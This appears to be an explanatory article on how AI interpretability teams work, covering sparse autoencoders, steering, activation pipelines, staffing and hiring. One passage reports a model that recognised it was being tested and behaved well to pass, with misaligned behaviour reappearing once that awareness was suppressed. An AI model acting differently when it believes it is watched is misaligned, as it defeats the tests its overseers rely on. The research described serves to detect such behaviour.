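# Engineers and researchers in large AI interpretability teams

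## What interpretability teams do and who works in them

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained AI model. Programmers write the code that trains a model, but not the procedure the trained model uses to answer a question. Training produces that procedure by adjusting billions of numbers until the outputs are good. The numbers come without labels, so interpretability researchers try to work out what they do. The largest teams have mostly practised mechanistic interpretability, the branch that looks for the steps of the model's computation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the aim as understanding the mechanisms behind a network's capabilities in order to reach concrete scientific and engineering goals.

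Many of those goals concern safety. A model can give a harmless answer because it has detected that someone is testing it, and a person who reads only the answer can't tell that this is the reason. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two of the companies that build the most capable models, have teams that look inside models for signs of this. So does Goodfire, a start-up founded in 2024 that works almost entirely on interpretability.

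### The basic concepts, with one example

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an *activation*, for each token. If the text is "we drove over the Golden Gate Bridge", the activations somewhere in the stack have to carry the information that it is about a particular bridge in San Francisco, because the model's next words depend on it. But a person who prints out an activation sees thousands of numbers and can't tell from looking at them that the text is about the bridge.

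A *feature* is a pattern in activations that seems to stand for one human-understandable concept. An activation can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. The pattern is often a fixed direction in that space, and the feature is more active the further the arrow reaches in that direction. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, then the mid-sized model Anthropic offered to customers. The passages that activate the feature most strongly are almost all about the bridge, while other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges activate it more weakly. It also responds to pictures of the bridge and to the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages, so it tracks something more general than an English phrase.

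Researchers look beyond single neurons, the individual computing units of a layer, because many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at exact right angles, but for a great many more that are nearly at right angles. Because only a few concepts are present at any one token, the slight overlap between directions interferes little with the model's computation. But it makes individual neurons hard for people to interpret, since each one carries a bit of many features.

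A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network trained to separate the features packed together in an activation. Its first half turns the activation into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Its second half tries to rebuild the original activation from the few remaining entries. Training penalises both inaccurate rebuilding and too much activity in the list. Each entry is a candidate feature, such as one for a bridge, that nobody specified in advance. A person or another AI model then reads the passages that activate an entry and labels it.

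Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and the bridge feature comes from the largest. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token. The SAEs left up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and about 65% of the features in the largest one were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

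*Steering* means changing a model's activations while it runs to change its behaviour. When Templeton and colleagues held the bridge feature at ten times its highest natural value, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This showed that the feature affects what the model writes. A feature could activate on mentions of the bridge without having any such effect.

A *probe* takes fewer resources to build than an SAE. To build one for the bridge, a researcher would save activations from some passages that mention it and some that don't, then train a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart. A probe detects a single property that the researcher picked in advance, whereas an SAE yields candidate concepts that nobody specified. In practice, teams more often build probes to detect things like harmful requests or lies.

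An *attribution graph* is a diagram of which features influenced which others as a model produced a particular output. If a user asks a model for the capital of the state that contains the Golden Gate Bridge, the graph might show a feature for the bridge influencing a feature for California, which combines with a feature for capital cities to produce "Sacramento". A graph with no California step would suggest that the model had memorised the answer or reached it by some other route. Anthropic's team has used attribution graphs to study multi-step reasoning and planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, another production model.

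Superposition is now in dispute. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), an essay Goodfire published as a working hypothesis, argues that the field misread its classic evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from an old image model in which almost no last-layer neurons made sense to a human. Cammarata reports that 99 to 100% of them do in a model with ordinary architectural improvements and the same size and training data. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), finds that neurons in language models are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. Templeton and colleagues had earlier compared random samples of 50 neurons and 50 features in Claude 3 Sonnet and found the neurons clearly harder to interpret. Both new papers come from Goodfire, and Cammarata worked on both, so it is too early to drop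 superposition. But if Goodfire is right, teams could study neurons directly and skip training large SAEs, which is some of the heaviest engineering they do.

### From one layer to production models

As recently as 2023, a few people could do this research on very small models. In October of that year, Anthropic's team published results from applying an SAE to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. The transformer is the standard design for language models, and production models have many layers. A one-layer model is quick to train and easy to analyze, but it contains little knowledge. Its features included one for predicting biology nouns after the word "the". Nobody yet knew whether the method would work on a large model, and Templeton and colleagues describe this as a major concern at the time.

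Their May 2024 paper answered that question for Claude 3 Sonnet, but the team had to work differently with this model. A badly planned training run would now waste a lot of computing power, so they first ran many smaller ones to find out how large an SAE to train and for how long. There were also too many features, 34 million, for people to read. To check the bridge feature and a few others, the team had a second model, Claude 3 Opus, score roughly 1,000 activations of each against a written rubric.

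The purpose of the work has changed too. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving safety problems directly. One of their examples comes from Anthropic. Before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's existing tests showed a misalignment rate of 0%, but this was misleading because the model had become much better at noticing tests and behaved well in order to pass. Interpretability researchers then did the reverse of the bridge experiment, subtracting the direction for "this is an evaluation" from the model's activations. According to Nanda and colleagues, misaligned behaviour came back at a rate of roughly 8%.

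Anthropic has since made a similar shift. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that the team used to focus on a long-term plan to understand models fully, but over the past year has moved towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning catches less. Another is that more incidents now require investigating what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

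Some projects are still small. In the October 2026 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's research notes, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, a newer tool for reading out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. Ayonrinde led that project in Anthropic's fellowship programme.

### Three kinds of job

Job titles vary between companies. Anthropic has advertised three roles on its interpretability team, and the bridge experiment helps show how they differ.

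Teams hire a *research scientist* mainly to choose questions, design experiments and interpret results. In the bridge experiment, the scientist asks whether the feature affects behaviour, decides what would count as a fair test, and judges whether the output supports the claim. The duties in Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Interpretability* include trying ideas quickly on toy models, running them at scale on large ones, analysing the resulting features and circuits (groups of connected features that together carry out some computation), explaining the results to colleagues, and building infrastructure.

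A *research engineer* mainly builds and runs the systems that experiments need, such as a service that colleagues rely on to pause a production model partway through its computation, change its activations and let it continue. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Interpretability* describes this as everyday work, along with training jobs that run across thousands of chips. In a week, an engineer might find out why one of those jobs is slow, fix the pipeline that feeds it saved activations, and get a research method ready for a safety audit with a deadline.

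The *infrastructure software engineer* maintains the systems that all the experiments share, and may never study a model's features. Anthropic's August 2026 job posting for a *Software Engineer, Infrastructure, Interpretability* describes an early hire on a new effort. The work covers secure environments for experiments on the company's most advanced models, storage for petabytes of research data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), chip scheduling, and tools for programmers. Typical questions in a week would be who may load which model, how long to keep old activations, and why a colleague's job is still waiting for hardware.

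The scientist and engineer roles overlap. Anthropic tells applicants for the scientist post that everyone on the team writes code, runs experiments and interprets results. Research engineers' involvement in the research varies by team.

### How many people do this work

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability worldwide in April 2024. Anthropic's team held 17 of them, after hiring 10 people during 2023. Its main groups worked on dictionary learning (the family of methods that includes SAEs), attention (the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens) and circuits.

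Later counts are larger but rougher. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates the staff of each organisation it lists, and its interpretability category adds up to about 122 people. Anthropic has 40 of these, Goodfire 29, the non-profit lab Transluce 15 and David Bau's academic group 12. The author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made a self-described intuitive guess. The figure for Anthropic seems to include its other safety researchers, which would make the total too high, but the total also leaves out the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and OpenAI because the list puts each of those companies entirely under a different heading. One commenter noted that the author's revisions of past years' figures had all been upward, and suggested that the current figures for the whole safety field might be too low by 50 to 100%.

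*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* groups people by research agenda instead of employer. It puts 100 to 200 full-time equivalents on reverse engineering, 20 to 40 on extracting knowledge that a model has but doesn't state, and 10 to 50 on detecting lies. Another page of the review, *Pragmatic interpretability*, gives a figure of 30 to 60. These figures shouldn't be added together because some researchers appear under several headings. Neel Nanda, for example, is listed under both lie detection and pragmatic interpretability. The two sources together suggest that the field at least doubled between early 2024 and late 2025, to between 100 and 300 people, though part of that growth may come from a looser definition of who belongs.

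Few public figures are available for 2026. TrueUp's *goodfire ai* (2026), an entry in a jobs database, lists Goodfire with 40 employees and 23 vacancies around the middle of the year. Only four of the vacancies were in software engineering and six were in marketing, so a company's headcount overstates the number of people who do interpretability. Demand for the skill has still risen. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire and Transluce among four outside groups that would assess OpenAI's models from inside the company. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported the same month that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire.

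### The disagreement about hiring

The field is small enough that a few dozen hires can change what gets studied, and there are three views on whom the large teams should hire. The *specialist view* is that infrastructure limits progress, so teams should hire experienced engineers even if they have never done research. The *combined-role view* is that the same people should do the research and write the code for it. The *concepts-first view* is that unsolved conceptual problems limit progress, so it is too early to hire people to scale up current methods.

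The choice affects who can contribute once an experiment needs thousands of chips and access to a confidential model. It also affects how people are trained and what happens to conceptual work, which includes the definitions, theory and experiments on very small models that researchers use to decide what to look for inside a model and what would count as finding it.

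## The engineering work, from saved activations to visual tools

To find something like the Golden Gate Bridge feature in a production model, a team has to save activations for a very large number of tokens, put them in random order, train an SAE on them, and build pages that show what each feature responds to. To steer with the feature, the team also needs a way to change activations while the model is writing. These steps require different skills and fail in different ways. Some mistakes crash a job within seconds, while others leave the team with a plausible but mislabeled feature.

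### Harvesting activations

*Activation harvesting* means running a model over text and saving its activations, with a record of which token each came from. On a small model this takes a few lines of code. PyTorch, a software library many researchers use to build models, lets a programmer attach a *hook*, a function that runs whenever a chosen part of the model finishes its calculation. The hook can save the result to a file.

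A simple method of collecting activations is too slow on a very large model. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* (February 2026) gives a detailed public example from work on Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Goodfire wanted activations from one layer for 3 billion tokens, about half of English Wikipedia. It gives a naive speed of 100 tokens a second, at which the job would take 347 days. Goodfire rounds this up to "over a year".

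The team therefore adapted SGLang, an open-source inference server, which is a program designed to run large models for many users as fast as the hardware allows. They reached 14,000 tokens a second on a node, which here is a machine with eight GPUs. At that rate, ten nodes finish 3 billion tokens in just under six hours. Goodfire also says that a more naive approach on the same hardware would take close to a week, or about 500 tokens a second per node. The engineering made the job nearly 30 times faster by that comparison, or 140 times faster by the 100-token baseline.

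The saved activations take up far more space than the text. Goodfire doesn't give the width of the layer, but the figure usually listed for Kimi K2 is 7,168 numbers. If that is right and each number takes 2 bytes, every token produces 14,336 bytes and the whole job produces about 43 TB. Goodfire reports about 33 TB after compression.

Goodfire describes four optimisations that make inference servers fast but interfere with a simple hook. One of them, *continuous batching*, merges requests that arrive at different times into one long row of tokens to keep the GPUs busy. A hook that expects one document per row will save a block that mixes documents, such as the end of a recipe followed directly by the start of an article about San Francisco.

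*Chunked prefill* limits memory use by cutting a long document into pieces and processing them one after another, so the activations for one document arrive in several batches. If the pieces are 4,096 tokens long, the tenth token of the third piece is token 8,202 of the document, but a simple hook would record it as token 10.

Kimi K2 is too large for one GPU, so Goodfire ran it with *tensor parallelism*, in which eight GPUs each hold a slice of the weights and combine their results at fixed points. A hook that saves activations on every GPU produces eight fragments of an activation if it runs before the GPUs combine their results, and eight copies of the whole activation if it runs afterwards.

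A *CUDA graph* is a recorded sequence of GPU operations that the GPU can replay without waiting for instructions from the computer's main processor. An ordinary hook is Python code that runs on the main processor, so a replay skips it. An engineer who needs the hook has to turn off CUDA graphs or copy the data another way.

Goodfire avoided two of these problems. It captured each activation just after the GPUs had combined their results, when a complete version already existed. It also realized that it could do without CUDA graphs, which mainly speed up *decode*, the phase in which a server writes new tokens one at a time. SAE training needs activations, but they don't have to be collected while the model is writing. Goodfire could prepare the model's answers beforehand and run them back through as prompts, using only *prefill*, the phase in which the server reads all the tokens of a prompt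 together. An engineer who didn't know that SAE training allows this could have spent a long time making hooks compatible with CUDA graphs for no benefit.

The remaining difficulty is to get the data out without making the GPUs wait. Goodfire's pipeline has three steps, each running at its own pace:

1. The GPU copies the activation into a reserved part of its own memory, which is fast, and the model carries on. The program also puts a small record in a queue, with the location of the copy, the tokens it belongs to, and a signal that shows when the copy is complete.
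2. A separate thread, a part of the program that runs alongside the model, waits for that signal and then moves the data to the computer's main memory.
3. A writer thread separates the mixed batch into documents, works out each token's true position, compresses the data and writes it to disk.

At the width assumed above, each node produces about 200 MB a second from a single layer. If the disk can't keep up, the reserved memory fills. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a general-purpose system of the same kind that lets the user choose what happens then. It can pause the model so that no data is lost, or skip some requests so that the model keeps its speed. The system also works with CUDA graphs, because the copying is itself a GPU operation and becomes part of the recording. It slowed bulk processing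 by only 0.4 to 6.8%, but took 11,000 lines of code.

Mistakes in the record of which token each activation came from are harder to notice than a slow pipeline, which leaves GPUs idle and makes the job run late. SAE training uses only the activations, not the text, so a run with every label off by one document will finish normally with a good loss. The error appears later, when someone opens the page for a feature that should respond to bridges and finds text from recipes. It is sensible to run a few documents through the slow, simple method as well and check that both methods give the same activation for the same token.

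Most of this work needs an engineer who understands GPUs and can modify a large program that somebody else wrote. It requires only a little knowledge of interpretability, but that knowledge can save a lot of engineering, as the decision about CUDA graphs shows.

### Storing and shuffling the data

An SAE trains on a few thousand activations at a time and adjusts its weights after each batch. Neighbouring tokens in a document tend to have related activations, so if one batch came entirely from an article about San Francisco and the next from a tax manual, each would pull the weights towards its own subject. Teams therefore mix activations from many documents before training. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says this is done to avoid unstable training.

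It is less clear how thorough the mixing has to be. That project found that a pool of a million tokens gave a reasonably uniform shuffle. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) also shuffled in groups of about a million for *Gemma Scope*, which produced more than 400 SAEs for Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 models. They guessed that a perfect shuffle would make little difference but didn't test this systematically.

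Anthropic chose to shuffle much more data together. Its 2024 engineering post, *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability*, discusses this problem. According to a summary of the post in *Enterprise AI Analysis*, by the consultancy OwnYourAI.com, Anthropic had 100 TB of activations to shuffle, far too much to hold in memory. Its original program reread the entire dataset for every chunk of shuffled output, which grew into a delay of several days. The team replaced it with a shuffle that works in several passes.

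Suppose that a worker can hold 100 GB in memory, so that 100 TB makes 1,000 chunks. The original method reads 100 TB a thousand times, or 100,000 TB in total. A two-pass shuffle reads it twice:

1. Workers read each of the 1,000 input chunks once and send every activation in it to one of 1,000 bins, chosen at random.
2. Workers load each bin, which now holds about 100 GB drawn from the whole dataset, shuffle it in memory and write it out.

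This method reads 200 TB, and the resulting order is as random as if all the data had been shuffled at once. If a worker can write to only 1,000 bins at a time, two passes can handle up to 100 TB, and a third pass raises the limit to 100,000 TB because each bin can be split into 1,000 smaller ones.

It is harder to decide when a better shuffle is worth building. Strad's *4 lessons from anthropic on scaling interpretability* summarises a recorded discussion in which Anthropic's researchers used shuffling as an example. Much of their code serves one experiment, so making it fast would waste time. But shuffling took up a growing share of each experiment as the data grew, until it made sense to stop and redesign it. To judge this well, an engineer needs to know which experiments the team will still be running in six months.

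A team can avoid the storage problem by not keeping the activations. *Llama Scope* (2024), a project that trained SAEs on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, did this because 2 bytes of text turn into about 8,000 bytes of activations. The model filled a buffer with activations, and the SAE trained on random samples from it. Once the SAE had used half of them, the model refilled the buffer and the program reshuffled it. But each new round of SAE training requires running the model again.

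Lieberum and colleagues made the opposite choice and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, or more than 22 million gigabytes. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them one more time. Storage made sense because they expected to train many SAEs with different settings on the same activations. They thought generating activations as needed was better if disk space is limited, the disks are too slow, or a team already knows exactly which settings it will use. Slow disks are a risk because training a single SAE on their 9-billion-parameter model required more than 1 GiB of data a second. To reduce the load on the disks, they used shared servers that read each piece of data once and passed it to several training jobs. Jobs that ran at different speeds no longer received the same data in the same order, which the team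 accepted for efficiency.

Newer research suggests that some teams store more activations than they need. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) kept total training fixed and varied how many different activations the SAE saw. With a total of 1.28 billion training tokens, an SAE with about 16,000 features trained on just 20 million activations, repeated 64 times, came within half a percentage point of the best run in the share of variation it explained. An SAE with about 128,000 features needed 160 million activations, repeated 8 times.

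Repetition can't help with a feature that never appears in the saved data. If a feature occurs with probability $p$ at each token, independently of other tokens, the chance that it is missing from $U$ tokens is $(1-p)^U$. A feature that appears on average once in 10 million tokens has about a one in seven chance of being absent from 20 million tokens, and about a one in nine million chance of being absent from 160 million. The true risk is higher because rare features tend to cluster within documents.

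Koriagin and colleagues tested SAEs with no more than 128,000 features. At their largest training budget, the required number of activations roughly doubled each time the number of features did. If that trend continued, an SAE with a million features would need between 1.3 and 2.6 billion different activations, which is close to the 3 billion that Goodfire saved. So their method could remove most of the storage work from small and medium-sized projects but might save the largest teams very little.

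### Training the sparse autoencoder

The mathematics of an SAE is short. Templeton and colleagues used this version for Claude 3 Sonnet, here with simpler symbols:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert\,\right]$$

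Here $\mathbf{x}$ is an activation and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how active feature $i$ is on it. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so most features can be completely inactive. The second line rebuilds the activation by adding the features' directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, each multiplied by how active its feature is. The SAE also learns the constant vector $\mathbf{c}$ and the constant numbers $b_i$. It is trained to reduce the loss $\mathcal{L}$, which is the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty for feature activity.

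The penalty includes the length of each direction, $\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert$, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without making the features any sparser. It could make every $f_i$ ten times smaller and every $\mathbf{d}_i$ ten times longer, which would cut the penalty by 90% and leave the rebuilt activation unchanged. Anthropic's earlier SAEs avoided this by fixing every direction at length one. In its April 2024 notes, Anthropic said that switching to the newer penalty was probably its most important improvement.

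The number $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy. Anthropic reported its effect on an SAE with 131,072 features, trained on a one-layer model. With $\lambda$ at 2, about 100 features were active on an average token and the normalised error was 3%. With $\lambda$ at 10, 20 features were active and the error was 13%. Because $\lambda$ is part of the loss, comparing losses between these runs doesn't show which is better, so someone has to look at the features and decide which set is more useful.

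The effect of $\lambda$ also depends on the size of the activations, so teams rescale them before training. A bug in the rescaling won't stop the run, but it will produce an SAE with far too many or too few active features, and someone who doesn't know what to expect may blame the model.

Although the equations are simple, the SAE can be enormous. With a million features and activations of width 7,168, the two halves of the network have

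$$2 \times 1{,}000{,}000 \times 7{,}168 \approx 14.3 \text{ billion}$$

weights. During training, each weight needs a gradient, which is the direction in which to adjust it, and two running averages that Adam, the usual training algorithm, keeps for it. That makes four numbers of 4 bytes each, or 16 bytes per weight and about 229 GB in all. An Nvidia H100 GPU with 80 GB of memory holds about a third of that. At 34 million features, the size of Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE, the same width would require 7.7 TB.

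There are two main ways to share this among chips. With data parallelism, every chip has a full copy of the SAE and trains on different activations. To keep the copies identical, the chips exchange gradients for all 14.3 billion weights after each batch, which is 57 GB. The alternative is to split the features among the chips. Each of eight chips would have 125,000 features and need 29 GB. Each chip computes its own features' contribution to the rebuilt activations, and the chips add these contributions together. For a batch of 4,096 activations, the sums take up only 117 MB.

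Lieberum and colleagues found the same pattern in practice and split features across chips for all but their smallest SAEs. With about 16,000 features, loading new data took longer than the calculations, so it was better to copy the SAE to each chip and divide the data. Eight of Google's TPUs processed a batch for a 131,000-feature SAE in 45 milliseconds, or about 91,000 tokens a second. At that rate, one training run of 8 billion tokens would take about a day, and the project released over 2,000 SAEs, counting the different sparsity settings. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, on the successor project, reports that the team again kept data parallelism to a minimum to limit communication between chips.

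Because these runs use so much compute, teams want to plan in advance how to allocate it. The compute needed to train an SAE is roughly proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so a team with a fixed budget can train a wide SAE for a few steps or a narrow one for many. Anthropic first studied this trade-off on a four-layer model, and Templeton and colleagues repeated the study in their small trial runs on Claude 3 Sonnet. The lowest loss at each budget fell approximately as a power law, so each doubling of compute reduced it by about the same proportion.

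The best number of features and the best number of steps both rose with the compute budget, features somewhat faster. With ten times more compute, the best number of features grew more than 3.2 times and the best number of steps less than 3.2 times. Equal growth would have meant about 3.2 times more of each, because 3.2 × 3.2 is roughly 10. Templeton and colleagues warn that this pattern may change at larger budgets. They also found that the best learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, fell as the budget rose, and they extended that trend to choose a rate for the bigger runs.

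These small runs didn't predict how many features would fail to activate in larger SAEs. Anthropic reported in its April 2024 notes that its training method left under 1% of features *dead*, meaning that they hadn't activated on any of 10 million samples. On Claude 3 Sonnet, about 2% of features were dead in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest therefore had only about 12 million working features, and the chips used memory and computing time on 22 million others that never activated in that sample.

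Dead features are easy to count, but it is harder to spot near-duplicates, which Anthropic had seen many of in wide SAEs under its older method. Standard measurements can also mislead. In one of Anthropic's comparisons, training for twice as long with half the features changed both parts of the loss by less than 1% but cut the number of active features per token by 30%. This step therefore needs experience with distributed training and enough research judgement to recognise a bad SAE whose loss looks good.

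### Running a model that researchers can steer

Once a team has a bridge feature, it can test the feature by steering. In the simplest form of steering, engineers replace an activation $\mathbf{x}$ with $\mathbf{x} + \alpha\mathbf{d}$, where $\mathbf{d}$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. This is one addition in code, but engineers have to apply it to the right tokens, at the right layer, and on every chip, while keeping the model fast enough for conversation.

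Steering happens during decode, when the model writes its answer, a phase Goodfire left out when it harvested activations. CUDA graphs are most useful in this phase, and a team has to fit steering into the recorded operations or accept slower answers. Goodfire later built on its harvesting server to steer Kimi K2 Thinking, but didn't explain how in its account. It could turn features up or down partway through the model's written reasoning, which is hard to influence through the prompt alone.

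*vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a plug-in for vLLM, another widely used open-source inference server. It lets a researcher choose the layers, direction and strength of steering separately for each request. A shared server may combine tokens from several researchers' requests in one batch, so the code has to track which rows belong to which researcher. Otherwise, one researcher's steering may alter the answers another receives.

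Splitting a model across several GPUs creates another chance for error. If eight GPUs each add the steering direction to their partial results before combining them, the combined result includes it eight times. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a system for steering models of up to 70 billion parameters split across GPUs. The paper says that steering large language models is "effectively not possible" with existing methods. That may have been true of public tools, but Anthropic had steered Claude 3 Sonnet two years earlier.

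Turning a feature off halfway through an answer doesn't fully undo its effect. To save time, the server stores intermediate results from earlier tokens and reuses them for each new one. Results stored while the bridge feature was on still carry that effect, and so do any sentences about the bridge that the model has already written. To compare two strengths fairly, a researcher should start the answer again.

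Even a hook that only reads activations can alter the output slightly. Servers often merge neighbouring operations and keep the intermediate results at high precision, but a hook placed in the middle can force the server to round and save them. In a test on a small Qwen model, Yu and colleagues found that most hook positions left the output bit-for-bit identical, but hooks on two of the quantities used to compute attention changed it at the usual 16-bit precision. A careful comparison between steered and normal answers therefore uses the same hooks for both.

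Steering can silently do nothing. If a setting points to the wrong layer or the server doesn't apply it, the model answers as usual, and the experiment seems to show that the feature has no effect. Researchers can check for this by first steering with a feature whose effect they already know.

A large team doesn't want every researcher to handle these details, so Anthropic built a tool named Garcon to handle them. A job posting that The Rundown AI republished describes it as a way to reach a model's internals from a notebook, an interactive page where researchers write and run code in small pieces. The model runs on the company's servers, and the researcher supplies a function to run at a chosen point inside it. The function can save the activation or return a changed one. The engineers who build such a tool need to know distributed systems well and guess what colleagues will want to try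 next. If the tool supports only a fixed set of changes, a researcher who wants a new one will have to wait for an engineer to add it.

### Feature dashboards and attribution graphs

A *feature dashboard* is a page that helps researchers work out what a feature stands for. It typically shows passages of text that activate the feature, with each token coloured by how active the feature is there, and a chart of how often the feature reaches each level of activity. A researcher may look through hundreds of dashboards in a day, so each must open almost at once, which requires doing the calculations in advance.

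*Enterprise AI Analysis* reports that Anthropic wanted examples for millions of features from 100 million data points. If each data point is a token and up to 300 features are active on it, the SAE produces as many as 30 billion feature activations. These are in text order, but a dashboard needs them grouped by feature. Searching the full set once for every feature would repeat the mistake of the original shuffle.

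Anthropic again used several passes. The general method is to split the text among many workers, each of which keeps its 20 strongest examples for every feature. Other workers then merge these lists and keep the 20 strongest overall. For an SAE with 34 million features, this produces about 670 million passages. Another pass calculates how active the feature is on every token around each example, so that the page can colour the tokens.

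The choice of examples affects what people believe about a feature. Templeton and colleagues showed passages from the 20 inputs that activated each feature most, and those for the bridge feature are convincing. But *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a reader's response to the paper, argues that naming features after their strongest examples gives a false sense of security. It estimates by eye from Anthropic's chart that the name fits fewer than 10% of the cases in which the bridge feature is active. In the rest, the activity is weaker and the text is usually about something else.

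Templeton and colleagues were open about this. Readers could open a larger random sample, and the paper shows how well the text matched the label at each level of activity. Still, most people who look at a dashboard will remember the examples at the top of the page. How much this matters depends on the use. The steering experiment worked as long as strong activity meant the bridge. But a monitor that raised an alarm whenever a "deception" feature was even slightly active could be wrong nine times out of ten, even if every example on the feature's dashboard was about deception.

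Engineers can reduce the problem by showing examples of weak, medium and strong activity side by side, with the share of all activations in each range. Other display choices can also mislead researchers. If the page shows only 20 words around each example, a feature that depends on something 500 words earlier will look meaningless. If the top 20 examples are copies of one web page, the feature will look narrower than it is. A dashboard that showed only text would not have revealed that the bridge feature also responds to pictures.

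An attribution graph describes one answer to one prompt. The viewer can explain each feature with dashboards prepared in advance, but the program has to calculate the connections between features for every prompt. *Circuit Tracing: Revealing Computational Graphs in Language Models*, Anthropic's 2025 methods paper, uses a replacement model in which readable features stand in for part of the original model's computation. The program runs the prompt, records which features are active, and calculates how strongly each one influences later features and the final word.

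The full graph is too big to read. If a prompt has 20 tokens and 10 features are active on each token at each of 30 layers, the graph has 6,000 features and up to 18 million connections between them. The program *prunes* it, keeping the features and connections that matter most for the output. Anthropic has released a version of the tool for outside researchers, with a viewer on the public site Neuronpedia, as Latent Space's *The Utility of Interpretability* describes.

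Pruning can mislead people much as the top 20 examples can. The graph for the state capital question may have no California feature because the model represented California through several weak features, each of which fell just below the cut-off. The graph would then make it look as if the model had memorised the answer. A researcher can distinguish this from actual memorisation only if the viewer lets them lower the cut-off and shows how much of the total influence pruning removed.

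The graph leaves out some of the computation at any cut-off. To make the connections easier to calculate, Anthropic's method holds fixed the model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens the model draws on at each point. The graph can therefore show that information about the bridge helped to produce "Sacramento", but not why the model drew on the word "bridge". An engineer who builds the viewer has to understand the method well enough to make that gap visible, because users could otherwise assume that a tidy diagram is complete.

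## What job postings and author lists show about hiring

Saving activations, training large SAEs and steering production models all require people who can run large computing systems. If the largest teams now depend on such people, their job postings should have changed since 2024. Anthropic's postings are the best test because copies survive from several dates and the company used one title, research engineer, for most of that time.

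A job posting shows what a company hoped to find in an applicant, but not how many people it hired or what work they did there. Companies also leave old postings online. In April 2024, Anthropic still had a research scientist posting up with a note that it had first appeared in early July, presumably of 2023. In that posting, the company planned to hire a few people over the next two or three months and then probably slow down. The date of a copy therefore gives only the latest possible date for the text.

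### Four engineering postings from Anthropic

The first three postings in this table come from Anthropic's own recruitment pages, and the fourth is a job board's copy.

| | Anthropic, April 2024 | Anthropic, January 2026 | Anthropic, April 2026 | Anthropic, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Research Engineer | Research Engineer | Research Engineer | Software Engineer, Infrastructure |
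| Duties | Build infrastructure; design and run experiments; reverse-engineer models; communicate results | Implement and analyse experiments; make research workflows reliable at scale; build research tools; help other teams use interpretability for safety | Build systems for training, for extracting activations and for steering; remove bottlenecks; design tools for researchers; help bring methods into safety audits | Own shared research environments, data systems and computing tools; lead work with security, storage and computing teams; fix problems that slow programmers down; turn research code into dependable audit pipelines |
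| Software experience | "Significant" | 5–10+ years | 5–10+ years | Significant, with secure and scalable infrastructure |
| Research experience | None asked for | Some, on empirical AI projects | Expressly not required | Expressly not required |
| Sample projects | Garcon; activation pipelines; training on many GPUs; quick launching and analysis of experiments; a plan for handling hardware faults; an attention visualisation | Garcon; a pipeline for petabytes of activations; training on many GPUs; quick launching and analysis of experiments; an attention visualisation | Garcon; a pipeline for petabytes of activations; training on many GPUs; a steered inference system | A secure environment for experiments on frontier model weights; management of petabytes of data; self-service scheduling; monitoring |
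| Salary | $280,000–520,000 | $315,000–560,000 | $315,000–560,000 | $320,000–485,000 |

Anthropic's April 2024 job postings listed the same four duties, word for word, for research engineers and research scientists, though infrastructure came first for engineers and third for scientists. But engineers needed significant software experience, while scientists needed a strong research record in any field and some work on interpretability.

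By April 2026 the engineers' list no longer included designing experiments, reverse-engineering models or communicating results. Anthropic had also changed its description of who would use the infrastructure. In 2024 it told engineers that they would build systems for the whole team, "including yourself". Two years later it wanted people who could translate researchers' needs into engineering solutions, which implies that the engineers would be building for other people.

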